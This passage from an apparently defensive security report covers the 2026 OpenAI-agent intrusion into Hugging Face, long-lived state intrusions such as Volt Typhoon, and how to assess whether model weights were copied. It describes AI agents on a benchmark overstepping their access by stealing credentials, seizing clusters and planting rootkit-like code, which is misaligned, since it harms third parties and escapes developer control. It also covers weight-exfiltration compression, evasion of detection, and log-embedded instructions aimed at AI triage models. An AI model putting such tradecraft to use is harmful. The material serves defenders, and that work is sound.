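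The warning reached people late. According to noze, several security tools produced signals during the attack, but the system did not raise their severity as it should have, so nobody saw the full extent of the attack in time. Tech Trenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack* reports instead that the software linked the signals but did not alert the team on call. In either case the delay mattered because, by OpenAI's estimate, the agents went from running code on one server to controlling several clusters in under 13 hours. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

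### Reconstructing about 17,600 actions

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions and sorted them into roughly 6,280 groups. The total is a minimum because it excludes any actions the responders could not recover. The recovered actions ran from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July, according to a summary of Hugging Face's timeline quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). Most of them failed, as Fortune (2026) reported in July.

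The investigators had an unusually good source in the agents' own logs. Hugging Face retrieved some of these while stopping the attack, from a rented server outside both companies that the agents had used as their base. It then matched the commands in the logs with its own records. The agents had split, compressed and encrypted much of their data, so a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets they had taken. The investigators found the rest after reproducing the encryption. A team that stopped after the first search would not have known to replace those remaining credentials.

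Reading so many records by hand would have taken days, so the investigators used AI models. The commercial models they tried first, which noze names as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable, refused because the logs were full of real attack code and the models' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The team then ran GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai with freely downloadable weights, on its own servers, which kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. With the model's help, the team rebuilt the sequence of events in hours.

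Hugging Face advises other defenders to prepare before an incident by choosing and testing a model they can run themselves. A frontier developer can use one of its own models without the safeguards that block customers. But if the intruder may have reached the servers that run the model, the team needs a verified copy on separate machines. Investigators should check the model's conclusions against the original logs, since a plausible mistake could lead them to leave a foothold in place.

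### Credentials and the rebuild

Hugging Face fixed the flaws in its dataset software, revoked the affected credentials, and began replacing others as a precaution. Revoking only the stolen tokens would not have been enough, because the agents had copied a signing key from the cluster's stored secrets. They had also found a credential that, because of an old configuration mistake, gave them full control of several clusters. They used another credential to enroll outside machines in the company's private network, and could reach 181 devices.

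Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean images. The agents had been working on ExploitGym, a test in which a model has to find and exploit software flaws, and had left pieces of benchmark code across Hugging Face's systems. Much of this code resembled a rootkit, an implant that hides an intruder who has full control of a machine. Responders struggled to tell the benchmark code from real rootkits and rebuilt a system whenever they were in doubt, according to Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face*, which reposts a news report on the CSA's post-mortem.

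As with an exposed gateway close to the weights, rebuilding a clean machine does far less harm than leaving an implant in place. To avoid rebuilding, analysts would have had to prove each suspicious file harmless and sort through thousands of lines of meaningless text that the agents had left. Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote the post-mortem, argued in an article for the training institute SANS that rebuilding from known-good images is better than trying to reconstruct an attack path that an AI may partly have invented.

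Hugging Face also checked that its published packages and container images still matched their expected hashes, which is good evidence that nobody had replaced them after release. The company had to rely on its investigation for the two-thirds of its infrastructure that it did not rebuild. An AI developer would also need to check the model files and datasets that it restores to rebuilt machines.

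### Differences from a state-linked intruder

The agents were trying to get the answers to a test rather than to gain lasting access. They made little effort to hide, and in many cases they left behind the keys to their encrypted files. They repeated actions that had already worked, and their searches contained the names of the benchmarks they were trying to solve. They ran potentially destructive calls to the cloud provider only as simulations, according to a Hugging Face employee quoted by Fortune. A state-linked intruder who wanted to stay would avoid most of this conspicuous activity, so Hugging Face's quick detection of the agents does not show that it would have detected such an intruder.

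Investigators would also have less help if the intruder were a state. OpenAI told Hugging Face about its agents and could search its own logs, but a state would normally deny involvement and keep its records secret. The two companies connected their cases on 20 July, when OpenAI reported some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes this as the moment OpenAI realised it was the same incident.

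The weaknesses in the clusters are more relevant, because a shared credential with too many permissions and a signing key stored among ordinary secrets would help any intruder, human or AI. OpenAI also warns that hostile groups may start to use teams of agents. A state-linked group that did so could leave misleading code to waste responders' time or draw them away from its real implant.

### How the public accounts changed

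Later accounts revised three details from the early reports, which had described a single agent, an unknown model and an attack over one weekend. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) drew on the Hugging Face team's account, and the alliance says it had discussed the case with nearly 700 security chiefs (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026). OpenAI then asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the agents' behaviour. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that they found about 1,200 agents exchanging messages, and that about 700 of these joined the attack.

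| Date in 2026 | Account | Main addition | What it left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face's first disclosure | An AI system had broken in and taken credentials | Who ran it, and whether it had reached customer data |
| 21 July | OpenAI's first statement | The agents were OpenAI's | The name of one of the two models |
| 27 July | Hugging Face's timeline | Dated actions and a list of affected data | Confirmation by an outside investigator |
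| 27 July | The CSA's post-mortem | The size of the rebuild and the reason for it | Whether its early findings would hold |
| 26 August | OpenAI's technical report | The attack on OpenAI's own network, and its clean-up | The name of the main model |
| 26 August | METR and Redwood Research's report | How the agents worked together | Events before 7 July and after 13 July |

Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI set the dates covered by the outside review. Those dates exclude the first compromise of the package mirror and the agents' return to it on 19 July, the events most useful for understanding persistence. OpenAI also hired the security firm CrowdStrike to check its findings, but that work was part of OpenAI's own response.

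The length of the attack depends on where the count begins. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that the recovered actions span about four and a half days, but that the agents were inside Hugging Face for only about two and a half. It adds that Hugging Face later corrected its own wording on this point. The CSA described two days of exploration, a quiet day and a final day of intense activity. This does not fit the daily counts from noze, in which the busiest day was the third, 11 July, with 7,677 actions, or 44 per cent of the total.

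The accounts also differ on what the agents took. The CSA counted three partial datasets, while Hugging Face listed five datasets as the only customer content involved. OpenAI's later report adds that the agents downloaded four private repositories of Hugging Face's own code. Breached.Company finds that the main accounts support one another on the forensics, but this is truer of the attack's route than of its extent.

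According to noze, Hugging Face's review found no unauthorised changes, branches or workflow edits in its code. But OpenAI reports that its agents changed a private repository and started its pipeline before the branch disappeared. Both accounts can be true if the review covered only what was still in the repositories, so a team in the same position should also check the code host's audit log for branches that no longer exist.

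## Searching for an intruder who may still be present

The AI agents that attacked Hugging Face made thousands of conspicuous attempts within a few days, but a state-linked intruder may log in only a few times a year with a real administrator's password. A single alert is unlikely to expose someone that careful, so a compromise assessment has to cover every system and, if possible, years of records.

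### Volt Typhoon

The clearest public example of a long-lasting intrusion is Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group that broke into US communications, energy, transport and water organisations. CISA's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, an advisory from February 2024, reports signs that the group had kept access to some networks for at least five years. CISA, the NSA and the FBI believe the group was preparing to disrupt infrastructure during a crisis or war, because its targets and behaviour did not fit ordinary espionage.

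The group usually entered through a flaw in a firewall or gateway and then obtained an administrator's credentials. After that, it connected through the victim's remote-access service, as staff do. It rarely used malware and worked mostly with administration tools already on the victim's computers, which is called living off the land. EDR software may not flag these tools because the company's administrators use them every day.

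The group regularly targeted the domain controllers' password database, which holds a hash of every account's password. It copied the database, probably to crack the hashes elsewhere, and then did little except explore the network and return for newer copies. In one network it probably copied the database from three domain controllers over four years.

Volt Typhoon also collected records of successful logins, which show when each person normally works. In some cases it may have avoided using stolen credentials outside office hours. It deleted selected log entries to hide what it had done.

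Some of this does not apply to an AI developer. Several victims were small organisations with limited security, so five years should not be used to predict how long an intruder would stay in the network of a company with a large security team. Volt Typhoon also took little data, whereas someone stealing weights must eventually move a very large file. But its method would work on most networks, and an AI developer has newer tools that an intruder could use. Kutscher describes QuietVault, a credential-stealing program that checked its victims' machines for AI command-line tools and used those tools to search for configuration files.

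### Known indicators and behaviour

An indicator of compromise is a detail from an earlier attack, such as a file's hash, an internet address or a domain name. A team can search for thousands of indicators in a few hours, and a match is often strong evidence. But an intruder can easily change any of them. *TTP-Based Hunting* (Daszczyszak, Ellis and colleagues, 2019), a report for US Cyber Command that MITRE (2020) made public, called detection based on indicators brittle and quickly outdated. Known indicators are of little use against a group that changes its tools for each victim, as the Brickstorm intruders did. In Volt Typhoon's intrusions there was often no malicious file to match, because the group used Microsoft's own tools, which had valid signatures.

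The text of a command is not a much better indicator. CISA's *Joint Guidance Identifying and Mitigating LOTL* (2024) gives the example of a Windows command that copies the password database and still works when the intruder abbreviates its words, so a rule that matches the full text will miss the short version. Defenders who search for behaviour look for the result instead, in this case a new copy of the database in an odd place. An intruder can easily switch to another command but still has to read the database to steal it.

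A match on behaviour is weaker evidence than a match on a known malicious file, because backup software copies the password database just as an intruder might. To tell intruders from legitimate software, the team needs a baseline, a description of what each account, program and machine normally does. With the network owners' consent, CISA's testers imitate attackers by living off the land (using tools already on the network), and defenders rarely detect them. In many of these tests, the organisation had no baseline.

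A baseline drawn only from past activity will include that of an intruder who has been present for years. The team should check the baseline against other sources, such as approved work requests, staff duties and the configuration engineers signed off. An administrator account that copies a database every three months may look regular in the logs but match no approved task.

Searching for indicators is a good first step because it takes little effort. CISA's *Technical Approaches to Uncovering and Remediating Malicious Activity* (2020), written with agencies in four other countries, combines it with three other methods. Frequency analysis looks for departures from normal volumes and times. Pattern analysis looks for repetition, such as a program that contacts the same address every hour. In the third method, experienced administrators review the unusual entries for anything that makes no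 sense to them.

### Preserving the evidence

A team that suspects an intruder should copy the evidence before analysing or repairing anything. *Guidelines for Evidence Collection and Archiving* (Brezinski and Killalea, 2002) recommends collecting evidence in order of volatility, starting with what will disappear soonest. The contents of the processor come first, then memory and the lists of running programs and network connections, followed by temporary files, disks, logs held on other machines, and archives. This order still makes sense because a restart erases memory but not the disk.

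A pod on an AI developer's training cluster usually loses its temporary files when it stops, so the team should copy them before the job ends. Logs on other machines come late in the collection order, but many systems delete old entries on a schedule. The team should suspend that deletion on the first day, or it may lose the oldest and most valuable week of records while it is copying memory.

Brezinski and Killalea advise investigators to run their own tools from read-only media, because an intruder may have altered the programs on the machine. They also recommend making an exact copy of each disk and analysing a second copy, so that the first stays untouched. Investigators should note how far each machine's clock is from the correct time. Otherwise a login on one server may seem to come before the theft of the password that made it possible.

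Disconnecting a suspect machine can destroy evidence, since some implants wipe their traces when they lose the network. It also warns the intruder, as do other early mistakes CISA lists, such as blocking the intruder's addresses, connecting to them out of curiosity, and resetting a few passwords. Investigators should discuss the case on a separate system, because an intruder with an administrator's account may be able to read their e-mail. If someone appears to be copying weights at that moment, the developer should cut the connection even if that destroys evidence.

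### The earliest possible entry date

The alert that starts an assessment may come long after the intruder got in. According to Kutscher, organisations were the first to detect the malicious activity in 52 per cent of Mandiant's investigations in 2025, up from 43 per cent a year earlier. In the rest, the first warning came from outside.

To decide how far back to search, the team lists the dates of the first known exploitation of each flaw that exposed its systems, the earliest known activity of the suspected group, and the oldest suspicious trace in its own records. It starts the search at the earliest of these dates and moves the start back whenever it finds an older trace.

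The published start date for a group's attacks can be years too late. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Best practices for event logging and threat detection* dates Volt Typhoon's attacks on critical infrastructure from mid-2021. But by February 2024 the group had been in some networks for five years, which puts those break-ins no later than early 2019. A victim from that time that searched only for activity since mid-2021 would miss the first two years or more of the intrusion.

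Often the logs do not go back far enough. Old backups can fill part of the gap because each preserves a disk as it was on one day. Some minor logs also last longer than the main ones. When searching for Volt Typhoon, CISA recommends checking the application log of the Windows database engine, which usually lasts longer than the security log and may record someone copying the password database. Disks can also retain traces of deleted files. In one network, the disk's index still listed a file that Volt Typhoon had created and then deleted.

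### Testing hypotheses on every system

The team uses the suspected group's known habits to write several hypotheses that are specific enough to test. For example, "Someone has copied the password database from a domain controller since January 2024" predicts particular traces on particular machines, and their absence from complete records would count against it. "Volt Typhoon is in the network" is too vague to test. The last column of this table gives a possible equivalent for the systems around model weights.

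| Known habit | Trace to look for | Innocent cause to rule out | Equivalent at an AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the password database | Database-engine events that mention a temporary folder | A backup | An account reading many entries in the store of secrets |
| Logging in with stolen credentials | Logins from two distant places within a short time | A change in the user's remote connection | A researcher's account opening another team's checkpoints |
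| Deleting logs | An event recording that someone cleared the security log | Maintenance | Someone switching off the audit log for one storage area |
| Relaying traffic through an internal server | New forwarding rules, or connections the server never made before | A newly installed product | A cluster's login server sending data to an unknown address |

On Linux machines, which most training clusters use, CISA suggests checking scheduled tasks, any added SSH keys, and any accounts that look like system accounts but allow a person to log in. Appliances, hypervisors and management controllers need the memory and firmware examinations described earlier.

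The team tests each hypothesis on every system, including those that seem unimportant. CISA advises keeping a record of which systems the team has searched and which problems remain open. Without this record, members of a large team can easily assume that someone else has searched a forgotten test server.

Each trace of an intruder can show defenders where else to search. In one water utility, Volt Typhoon logged in remotely with an administrator's credentials and spent nine months moving to a file server, a domain controller, a database management server and a vCenter server. If the utility's team had first noticed the intruder on the file server, the logins there would have pointed to the administrator's account, and searching for that account elsewhere could have led to the other three machines. The group had stolen data from the domain controller, so every account in the domain would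 then have been suspect. The vCenter server held saved connections that could have given the group access to water treatment plants, so the plants also needed checking.

When the team finds a new account, tool or date, it adds the find to its list and begins another pass, because it searched earlier systems without knowing to look for it. The search ends when one full pass, covering every system and every hypothesis back to the final entry date, adds nothing to the list. That result is weaker evidence if there was much the team could not examine.

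The search can take months in a large organisation, and the intruder may extend their access in the meantime. CISA allows for quietly reducing the privileges of affected accounts instead of disabling them. An AI developer could also tighten the limits on data leaving its weight storage and describe the change to staff as routine maintenance.

### The records a search needs

Most hypotheses depend on a few kinds of record.

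| Record | Contents | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-in | Account, time, device and source address | Someone using a stolen credential from an unfamiliar machine |
| Process | Each program that ran, its command text, and the program that started it | An administration tool in the wrong hands |
| Network flow | Which machines exchanged data, when and how much, but not the content | A large transfer, or two machines that had never communicated before |
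| Name lookup | The domain names each machine asked for | A command server whose internet address keeps changing |
| Control plane | Each administrative request and the identity behind it | A new account, or a new machine attached to weight storage |

Default logging settings often omit details needed for the search, such as the full text of commands. Administrators have to enable this logging before the intrusion, because they cannot recover records that were never made.

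The Australian Cyber Security Centre ranks log sources by how likely an intruder is to target them and how much harm would follow. Critical systems and data come first, followed by internet-facing services and identity servers. Build pipelines and stores of secrets rank seventh, and hypervisor hosts are in a separate, lower-priority group. An AI developer should move all three up, because any of them can bring an intruder close to the weights. After the Brickstorm campaign, Kutscher recommended sending hypervisor logs to central, long-term storage.

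### How long to keep the records

The median dwell time in Mandiant's 2025 investigations was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. Mandiant (2026) links the rise to intruders who stay hidden for longer, often on devices at the edge of the network. Most of these cases involve attackers other than spies, so the overall median is a poor guide to how long spies go undetected. The median for espionage cases was 122 days, so a company that keeps 90 days of logs would have lost the record of the intruder's entry in at least half of them.

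| Evidence | Time before discovery | Covered by 90 days of logs? | Covered by one year? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Mandiant cases, median | 14 days | Yes | Yes |
| Espionage cases, median | 122 days | No | Yes |
| Brickstorm, average | 393 days | No | No |
| Volt Typhoon, some networks | At least five years | No | No |

In 2020 CISA and its partners recommended keeping logs for at least one year. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that an intrusion can take up to 18 months to discover, and lets each organisation set the retention period based on its own risk assessment. For an AI developer, 18 months is a sensible minimum. Sign-in and control-plane records for the systems around the weights are worth keeping for several years, and they take up far less space than a full record of network traffic. Older records can go into cheap storage that is slow to search.

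A long log history is useless if the intruder can edit it. CISA recommends sending logs to a central store outside the ordinary network, where nobody can change or erase existing entries. The store also needs its own administrators and credentials. If it relies on the company's main directory, an intruder who controls that directory can log in to the store and may be able to shorten the retention period or delete the whole account.

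Write-once storage protects only the records that reach it. An intruder can stop a machine from sending records or falsify them at the source, as Line Viper did on Cisco firewalls. The central store should therefore raise an alert when a machine that normally sends records every minute stops sending them.

### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a network produces one million events a day, ten of them hostile. A detector catches 90 per cent of hostile events and wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of harmless ones, which sounds accurate. In one day it produces:

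true alerts = 10 × 0.9 = 9

false alerts = 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

chance that an alert is real = 9 ÷ 1,009 ≈ 0.9 per cent

The detector misclassifies only a small share of events, but there are 100,000 times as many harmless events as hostile ones. If each alert takes ten minutes to check, the company needs 21 analysts working eight hours a day to find nine hostile events. Reducing false alerts is usually more useful than catching more hostile events, because cutting the false-alert rate to 0.01 per cent would remove about 900 false alerts a day, while raising the detection rate to 100 per cent would add only one true alert.

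Another remedy is to combine signals, for example by investigating an event only if two detectors, each as good as the first, both flag it.

| Rule | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Two detectors with unrelated errors | 8.1 | 1 | 89% |
| Two detectors, where the second repeats a tenth of the first's false alerts | 8.1 | 100 | 7.5% |

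Combining detectors helps much less when they make the same mistakes. For example, an administrator who repairs a server at 3 a.m. will trigger alerts for both unusual hours and unusual tools. A team gains more from combining signals with different causes, such as a login from a new device and a large transfer out of weight storage.

The team can also group alerts by account. If the 1,000 false alerts fall at random on 5,000 accounts, only about six accounts will receive three or more in a day, while an account that an intruder uses for all ten hostile events will usually receive about nine. But in practice, false alerts cluster on administrators and on automated programs such as vulnerability scanners. CISA recommends defining when each automated program should run, from which machine and on which systems, so that the team can ignore expected activity without ignoring everything the program's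 account does.

None of this is enough against an intruder as quiet as Volt Typhoon. With ten hostile events a year instead of ten a day, the original detector would produce about 365,000 false alerts a year and nine true ones. A narrow hypothesis works better because it concerns far fewer events. If a company has 20 domain controllers and backs up each one nightly, it should see 20 copies of the password database a day. The team can compare every copy with the backup schedule and investigate any that the schedule doesn't explain.

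### Decoys

A decoy is a false account, key or file that no employee or program has a reason to use. A team might leave a false cloud key on a build machine, or place a file that resembles a model checkpoint beside real ones, and set an alert for any attempt to use or read it. The decoy must not give access to anything valuable. Decoys avoid most of the base-rate problem because harmless activity rarely involves them.

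Decoys can trigger some false alerts. Backup programs and virus scanners read every file they find, and a curious researcher may open a decoy checkpoint with an interesting name. The team should exclude known programs from the alerts by identity and tell as few people as possible about the decoys.

The absence of a decoy alert is much weaker evidence than an alert. Suppose a team thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that an intruder is present. It estimates a 30 per cent chance that an intruder would touch one of its decoys within three months, and a 1 per cent chance that an innocent person would. If someone touches a decoy, the chance that an intruder is present rises to about 88 per cent. If nobody does, it falls only to about 15 per cent, because most intruders would have missed the decoys.

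A careful group may recognise a decoy. Volt Typhoon collected records of successful logins, which would have shown it which accounts people used, so a decoy administrator account that never logged in would have looked suspicious. Defenders can make such an account more convincing by scheduling occasional logins from a known machine. A decoy checkpoint needs a plausible size and date, but an intruder who watches the training jobs may still notice that none of them loads it.

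### AI-assisted hunting

AI models can read far more alerts than human analysts and can connect events from different systems. The best real example from 2026 is still the Hugging Face intrusion, in which a language model linked several signals of the attack but the warning reached people late. One detected attack is not enough to estimate an error rate, and these intruders were unusually noisy.

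Elastic's test of its own product, Attack Discovery, is weaker evidence. Elastic recreated the Hugging Face intrusion with mock data based on public accounts, and the product's language models grouped the alerts into a connected attack. The company published no rate of false alerts or missed attacks. The test also used an attack that was already publicly known, so it does not show how the product would perform on a quiet intrusion hidden among ordinary work. In another article, Elastic advertises a cut in the time needed to sort an alert from 30 minutes to under three, but this figure does not measure accuracy.

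Elastic's advice on what to look for is more useful. It recommends alerts for a few outcomes that attackers find hard to avoid, such as a data-processing program opening a command line, or someone collecting credentials and then using them from an unfamiliar place. These alerts should stay on even for approved AI agents. Exempting an agent because its work is varied would let an intruder operate through it without triggering them.

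Before relying on a model to sort alerts, a developer should measure how many hostile events it misses and whether those misses are random. Suppose the model receives the 1,009 daily alerts from the earlier example, correctly dismisses 98 per cent of the false ones, and keeps eight of the nine true ones. Analysts then have 28 alerts to read instead of 1,009, but they miss one hostile event a day. That is a good exchange if the misses are random, because the intruder's other actions will still reach an analyst. But if the model always treats a certain administration tool as harmless, an intruder who relies on that tool will never appear in the 28 alerts.

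Checking a sample of dismissed alerts is unlikely to reveal this problem. The model dismisses 981 alerts a day, only one of them real, so a random sample of 50 has about a 5 per cent chance of including it. The developer will learn more by having testers carry out known hostile actions, including slow ones that use only built-in tools, and counting how many the model passes on. The tests should also include log entries containing instructions to ignore them, because an intruder can put such instructions in file names and other details that the model reads.

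## Working out whether the weights were copied

Finding an intruder does not settle whether they copied the weights. Someone can spend months in a network without reaching the weight storage, or copy a model within days and leave before anyone starts looking. Most evidence of an intruder's presence comes from logins, programs and altered devices, but to establish copying, investigators mostly need to look for reads of the weights and data leaving the network.

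If copying is under way, the developer should cut the connection before it finishes searching for the intruder's footholds. Otherwise, it has some time to find them all first. A theft is serious even before anyone uses the copy. In a June policy proposal, Anthropic (2026) counted unauthorised exfiltration of weights as a critical safety incident in its own right.

### How long copying takes

The basic calculation is:

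time = size ÷ transfer rate

A model with one trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), stored at one byte each, takes up 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. At 10 megabits a second, which is slower than many home internet connections, copying it takes about 9 days. At 1 megabit a second, it takes about 93 days. A slower transfer is harder to notice, but it gives the developer longer to discover the intruder.

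Investigators can also use the formula in reverse. An intruder who had access for 30 days would have needed to send an average of about 3 megabits a second to take the whole terabyte, so investigators can search for machines that together sent unexplained data at that average rate or higher.

### How compression shortens the estimate

An intruder may not need to send the full terabyte. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) tested how far a thief could compress a model before sending it. Developers compress models to run them more cheaply, but those models have to work immediately. A thief can compress a model much further, because a badly damaged copy can be repaired afterwards with more training.

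The best result came from Qwen2-1.5B, a small open model with 1.5 billion parameters. Brown and colleagues reduced it from 16 bits per parameter to 1.15 and retrained it on a billion tokens, about 0.01 per cent of the amount used to train the original. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing earns about 25 per cent, fell only from 56.5 to 54.9 per cent. Brown and colleagues describe this as 16-fold compression, but reducing 16 bits to 1.15 is about 14-fold. A model already stored at one byte per parameter would shrink about sevenfold.

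Applied to the one-trillion-parameter model, the compression levels in the study give these times:

| Bits per parameter | Size | Time at 10 megabits a second | Time at 1 megabit a second | Exam score before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 terabyte | 9 days | 93 days | No compression |
| 3.01 | 376 gigabytes | 3.5 days | 35 days | 70.5 to 65.5 (7 billion parameters) |
| 2.26 | 283 gigabytes | 2.6 days | 26 days | 70.5 to 61.2 (7 billion parameters) |
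| 1.15 | 144 gigabytes | 1.3 days | 13 days | 56.5 to 54.9 (1.5 billion parameters) |
| 0.58 | 73 gigabytes | 16 hours | 7 days | 56.5 to 48.4 (1.5 billion parameters) |
| 0.1 | 12.5 gigabytes | 3 hours | 28 hours | Not tested |

The larger model lost more of its ability, but Brown and colleagues retrained it on only 50 million tokens, which may explain some of the difference. The last row comes from their suggestion that Llama-3-70B, a model from Meta, might shrink 160-fold. They based this on how closely the compressed weights matched the originals and did not test the compressed model's abilities. The study does not show that a frontier model would survive compression this strong. Still, a developer deciding whether to cut a connection should assume strong compression, because an unnecessary interruption does less harm than a completed theft. If 150 gigabytes of unexplained data have left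 the network, the intruder may already have the whole model and not just 15 per cent of it.

Brown and colleagues also estimated how long it would take to steal weights from a developer that inspects its outgoing traffic. In their scenario, the intruder controls a server that answers users and can read the unencrypted weights, but has to hide them in the model's answers to as many as 200,000 fake customer accounts. Stolen data makes up a tenth of each answer, and the developer has a 0.1 per cent chance of noticing each day. Under these assumptions, stealing a model with 1.8 trillion parameters at 16 bits each would take about 6,000 days if the service produces only text, or 188 days if the intruder first compresses the model 32-fold. If each user also receives one image a day, the theft would take 118 days without compression and less than four with it.

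These estimates depend heavily on the daily chance of detection, which nobody has measured. If it is 0.1 per cent, the intruder has an 83 per cent chance of finishing the 188-day transfer unnoticed, but if it is 1 per cent, that falls to 15 per cent. The estimates also leave out the work of compressing the weights on the developer's own servers, which monitoring might detect.

The paper tests two ways of making this kind of theft harder. The first, training a model to resist compression, made it only 3 to 10 per cent harder to compress, which would add about three hours at most to the 1.3-day transfer in the table. The second regularly rearranges the weights without changing the model's answers, so that pieces copied on different days do not fit together. Brown and colleagues found that an attacker could undo much of the rearrangement for a single layer, though recovering a whole model seemed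 much harder.

### Reconciling storage and network records

To find out whether anyone copied the weights, the team first lists every place that holds them, including old checkpoints and backups. It then checks whether legitimate work by staff or programs explains each record of the weights being accessed or moved.

| Record | What to compare it with | How copying could escape it |
|---|---|---|
| Storage read logs | Planned deployments, training restarts and tests | The intruder takes the weights from a server's memory |
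| Use of decryption keys | Reads in the storage log | The server has already decrypted the weights |
| Outbound volume per server | Answers to users and other expected traffic | The data leaves through a connection that nobody measures |
| Cloud snapshots (saved copies of disks) and copies to other accounts | Approved changes in the control plane | The data stays inside the cloud provider's network and never passes the developer's meters |
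| Backup movement | The backup schedule and approved restores | Someone restores a backup on an unmonitored machine |
| Physical media | Disk serial numbers, disposal records and visitor logs | Someone copies a disk and puts it back |

Suppose a developer starts 40 inference servers in a day, and each should read the weights once. The storage log shows 41 full reads, and the key service log shows 41 decryption requests. A server may have crashed and loaded the model again, in which case its own log should show the restart. If no server restarted, the team identifies the machine that made the extra read and checks how much data it sent out of the network. Even if that total is small, the machine may have passed the weights to another one inside the network, so the team has to trace internal transfers too.

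Disagreements between records from different systems are useful because an intruder who can edit one record may not be able to edit the others. For example, a full read without a key request suggests that someone took an encrypted file, which is useless until they get the key. Cloud providers usually charge for data that leaves their network, so their bills can provide another total to compare with the developer's measurements.

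### Outbound limits as an upper bound

On a network with unlimited outbound traffic, the team may have to examine a vast number of connections to rule out a theft. A limit lets it calculate the most that could have left:

maximum copied = outbound limit × time the intruder had access

With a limit of 1 megabit a second and 20 days of access, an intruder could have copied at most 216 gigabytes. This rules out an uncompressed copy of the one-terabyte model but not the 144-gigabyte version. Suppose the meters show that only 90 gigabytes left the network, of which 80 match answers to customers. If the intruder could hide data in a tenth of those answers, they could have taken 8 gigabytes that way, plus the 10 unexplained gigabytes. Only the untested 0.1-bit version would fit in that total of 18 gigabytes.

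The limit has to cover every server that holds the weights, because an intruder could otherwise take a different part from each. It also has to be low compared with the size of the model, which is difficult for a popular service. Brown and colleagues assume 100 million daily users who each receive ten pages of text, which adds up to 3 terabytes a day. With a limit that high, an intruder who used all the capacity could send out the one-terabyte model in eight hours, although users would soon notice that their answers had stopped.

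Developers can limit leaks through this route, but not prevent them entirely, by matching outgoing traffic to requests. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends that no message leave an inference server unless it answers an incoming request. An intruder would then have to request the data from outside, through an account the developer can examine. Replaying answers on a trusted server can reveal data hidden in them, but Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, found that very slow leaks could escape this check.

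Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) gives the most detailed public description of such limits at an AI developer. The company called its limits preliminary and experimental, and expected to lower them over time until copying the weights unnoticed would be very difficult, even for an attacker who had otherwise seriously compromised its systems. Setting the limits had already forced it to learn how data leaves its network, which helped its detection work. In its February 2026 risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic claimed only that the limits make copying several terabytes of weights slower and easier to detect. The same report lists a separate control that stops anyone from writing weights to cloud storage outside the company's perimeter, which a limit on network traffic might miss.

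Neither description gives the actual rate, so outsiders cannot calculate the upper bound. There are good reasons for secrecy, and Anthropic says it redacts its public safety roadmap partly to avoid telling attackers about its protections. The bound also depends on exceptions. A single exempt machine with access to the weights would make the calculation unreliable, and in 2025 Anthropic was still working to reduce exceptions and bypasses to its controls. Investigators therefore need both the limit's current value and its history, including every temporary change.

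### What the records can miss

If the traffic logs for part of the intrusion are missing, the team can still use the limit on outbound traffic to work out the most data that could have left in that period, provided it can show that the limit was working. If it can't, the developer should treat a theft as possible, even if the surviving logs look clean.

The team should add up unexplained transfers across the whole intrusion instead of judging each one separately, because an intruder can copy a model in parts. An intruder who took half the weights in June may return for the other half in September if the developer still uses the same version. Brown and colleagues assume that part of a model is worth far less than all of it, which is reasonable for a single interrupted transfer but can understate the risk when the intruder is able to return.

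Insiders can make copying look legitimate. Investigators can find reads outside an approved period by comparing the storage log with Anthropic's two-person approvals, which require a stated reason and expire automatically. But this comparison won't expose an approved employee who misuses the weights after reading them. A terabyte also fits on a pocket-sized drive, and carrying one out of the building bypasses the limit on outbound traffic.

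Partners' systems are harder to check because the developer may not control the logs. The forum post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* infers that Claude's weights are in many Amazon, Google and Microsoft data centres, based on where customers can use the model. Anthropic requires such partners to have equivalent protections, including audit logs. These logs help an investigation only if the partner keeps them long enough and hands them over quickly.

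After a breach at a partner, a company may have to wait days for the partner's findings. Fireworks AI, which runs models for other companies, was breached twice in October 2026. In the later breach, criminals reached its development machines through an outside cloud provider and took datasets and other AI-related data (Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*). The earlier breach exposed partly built models in some cases, according to UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* (2026), which relayed a Bloomberg report. One customer, the software company Notion, heard about an incident on 2 November but learned only on 6 November that hackers might have accessed its customers' data. The public accounts do not establish that anyone took a frontier model's weights.

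### Theft, imitation and unauthorised use

A rival can imitate a model without entering the developer's network. In distillation, it sends the model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. News reports sometimes call this copying too. For instance, The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) names Moonshot and DeepSeek among Chinese labs accused of copying Anthropic's models. The accusation is that they imitated the models by using them, so it is not evidence that either company stole weights.

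Distillation leaves evidence in customer records, such as groups of linked accounts that ask many similar questions, while storage logs should show nothing unusual. The resulting model also differs from the original, usually performing noticeably worse. The distinction between distillation and copying weights is not perfect. Brown and colleagues cite earlier research that recovered a model's exact final layer through its public interface, though that is far from the complete set of weights.

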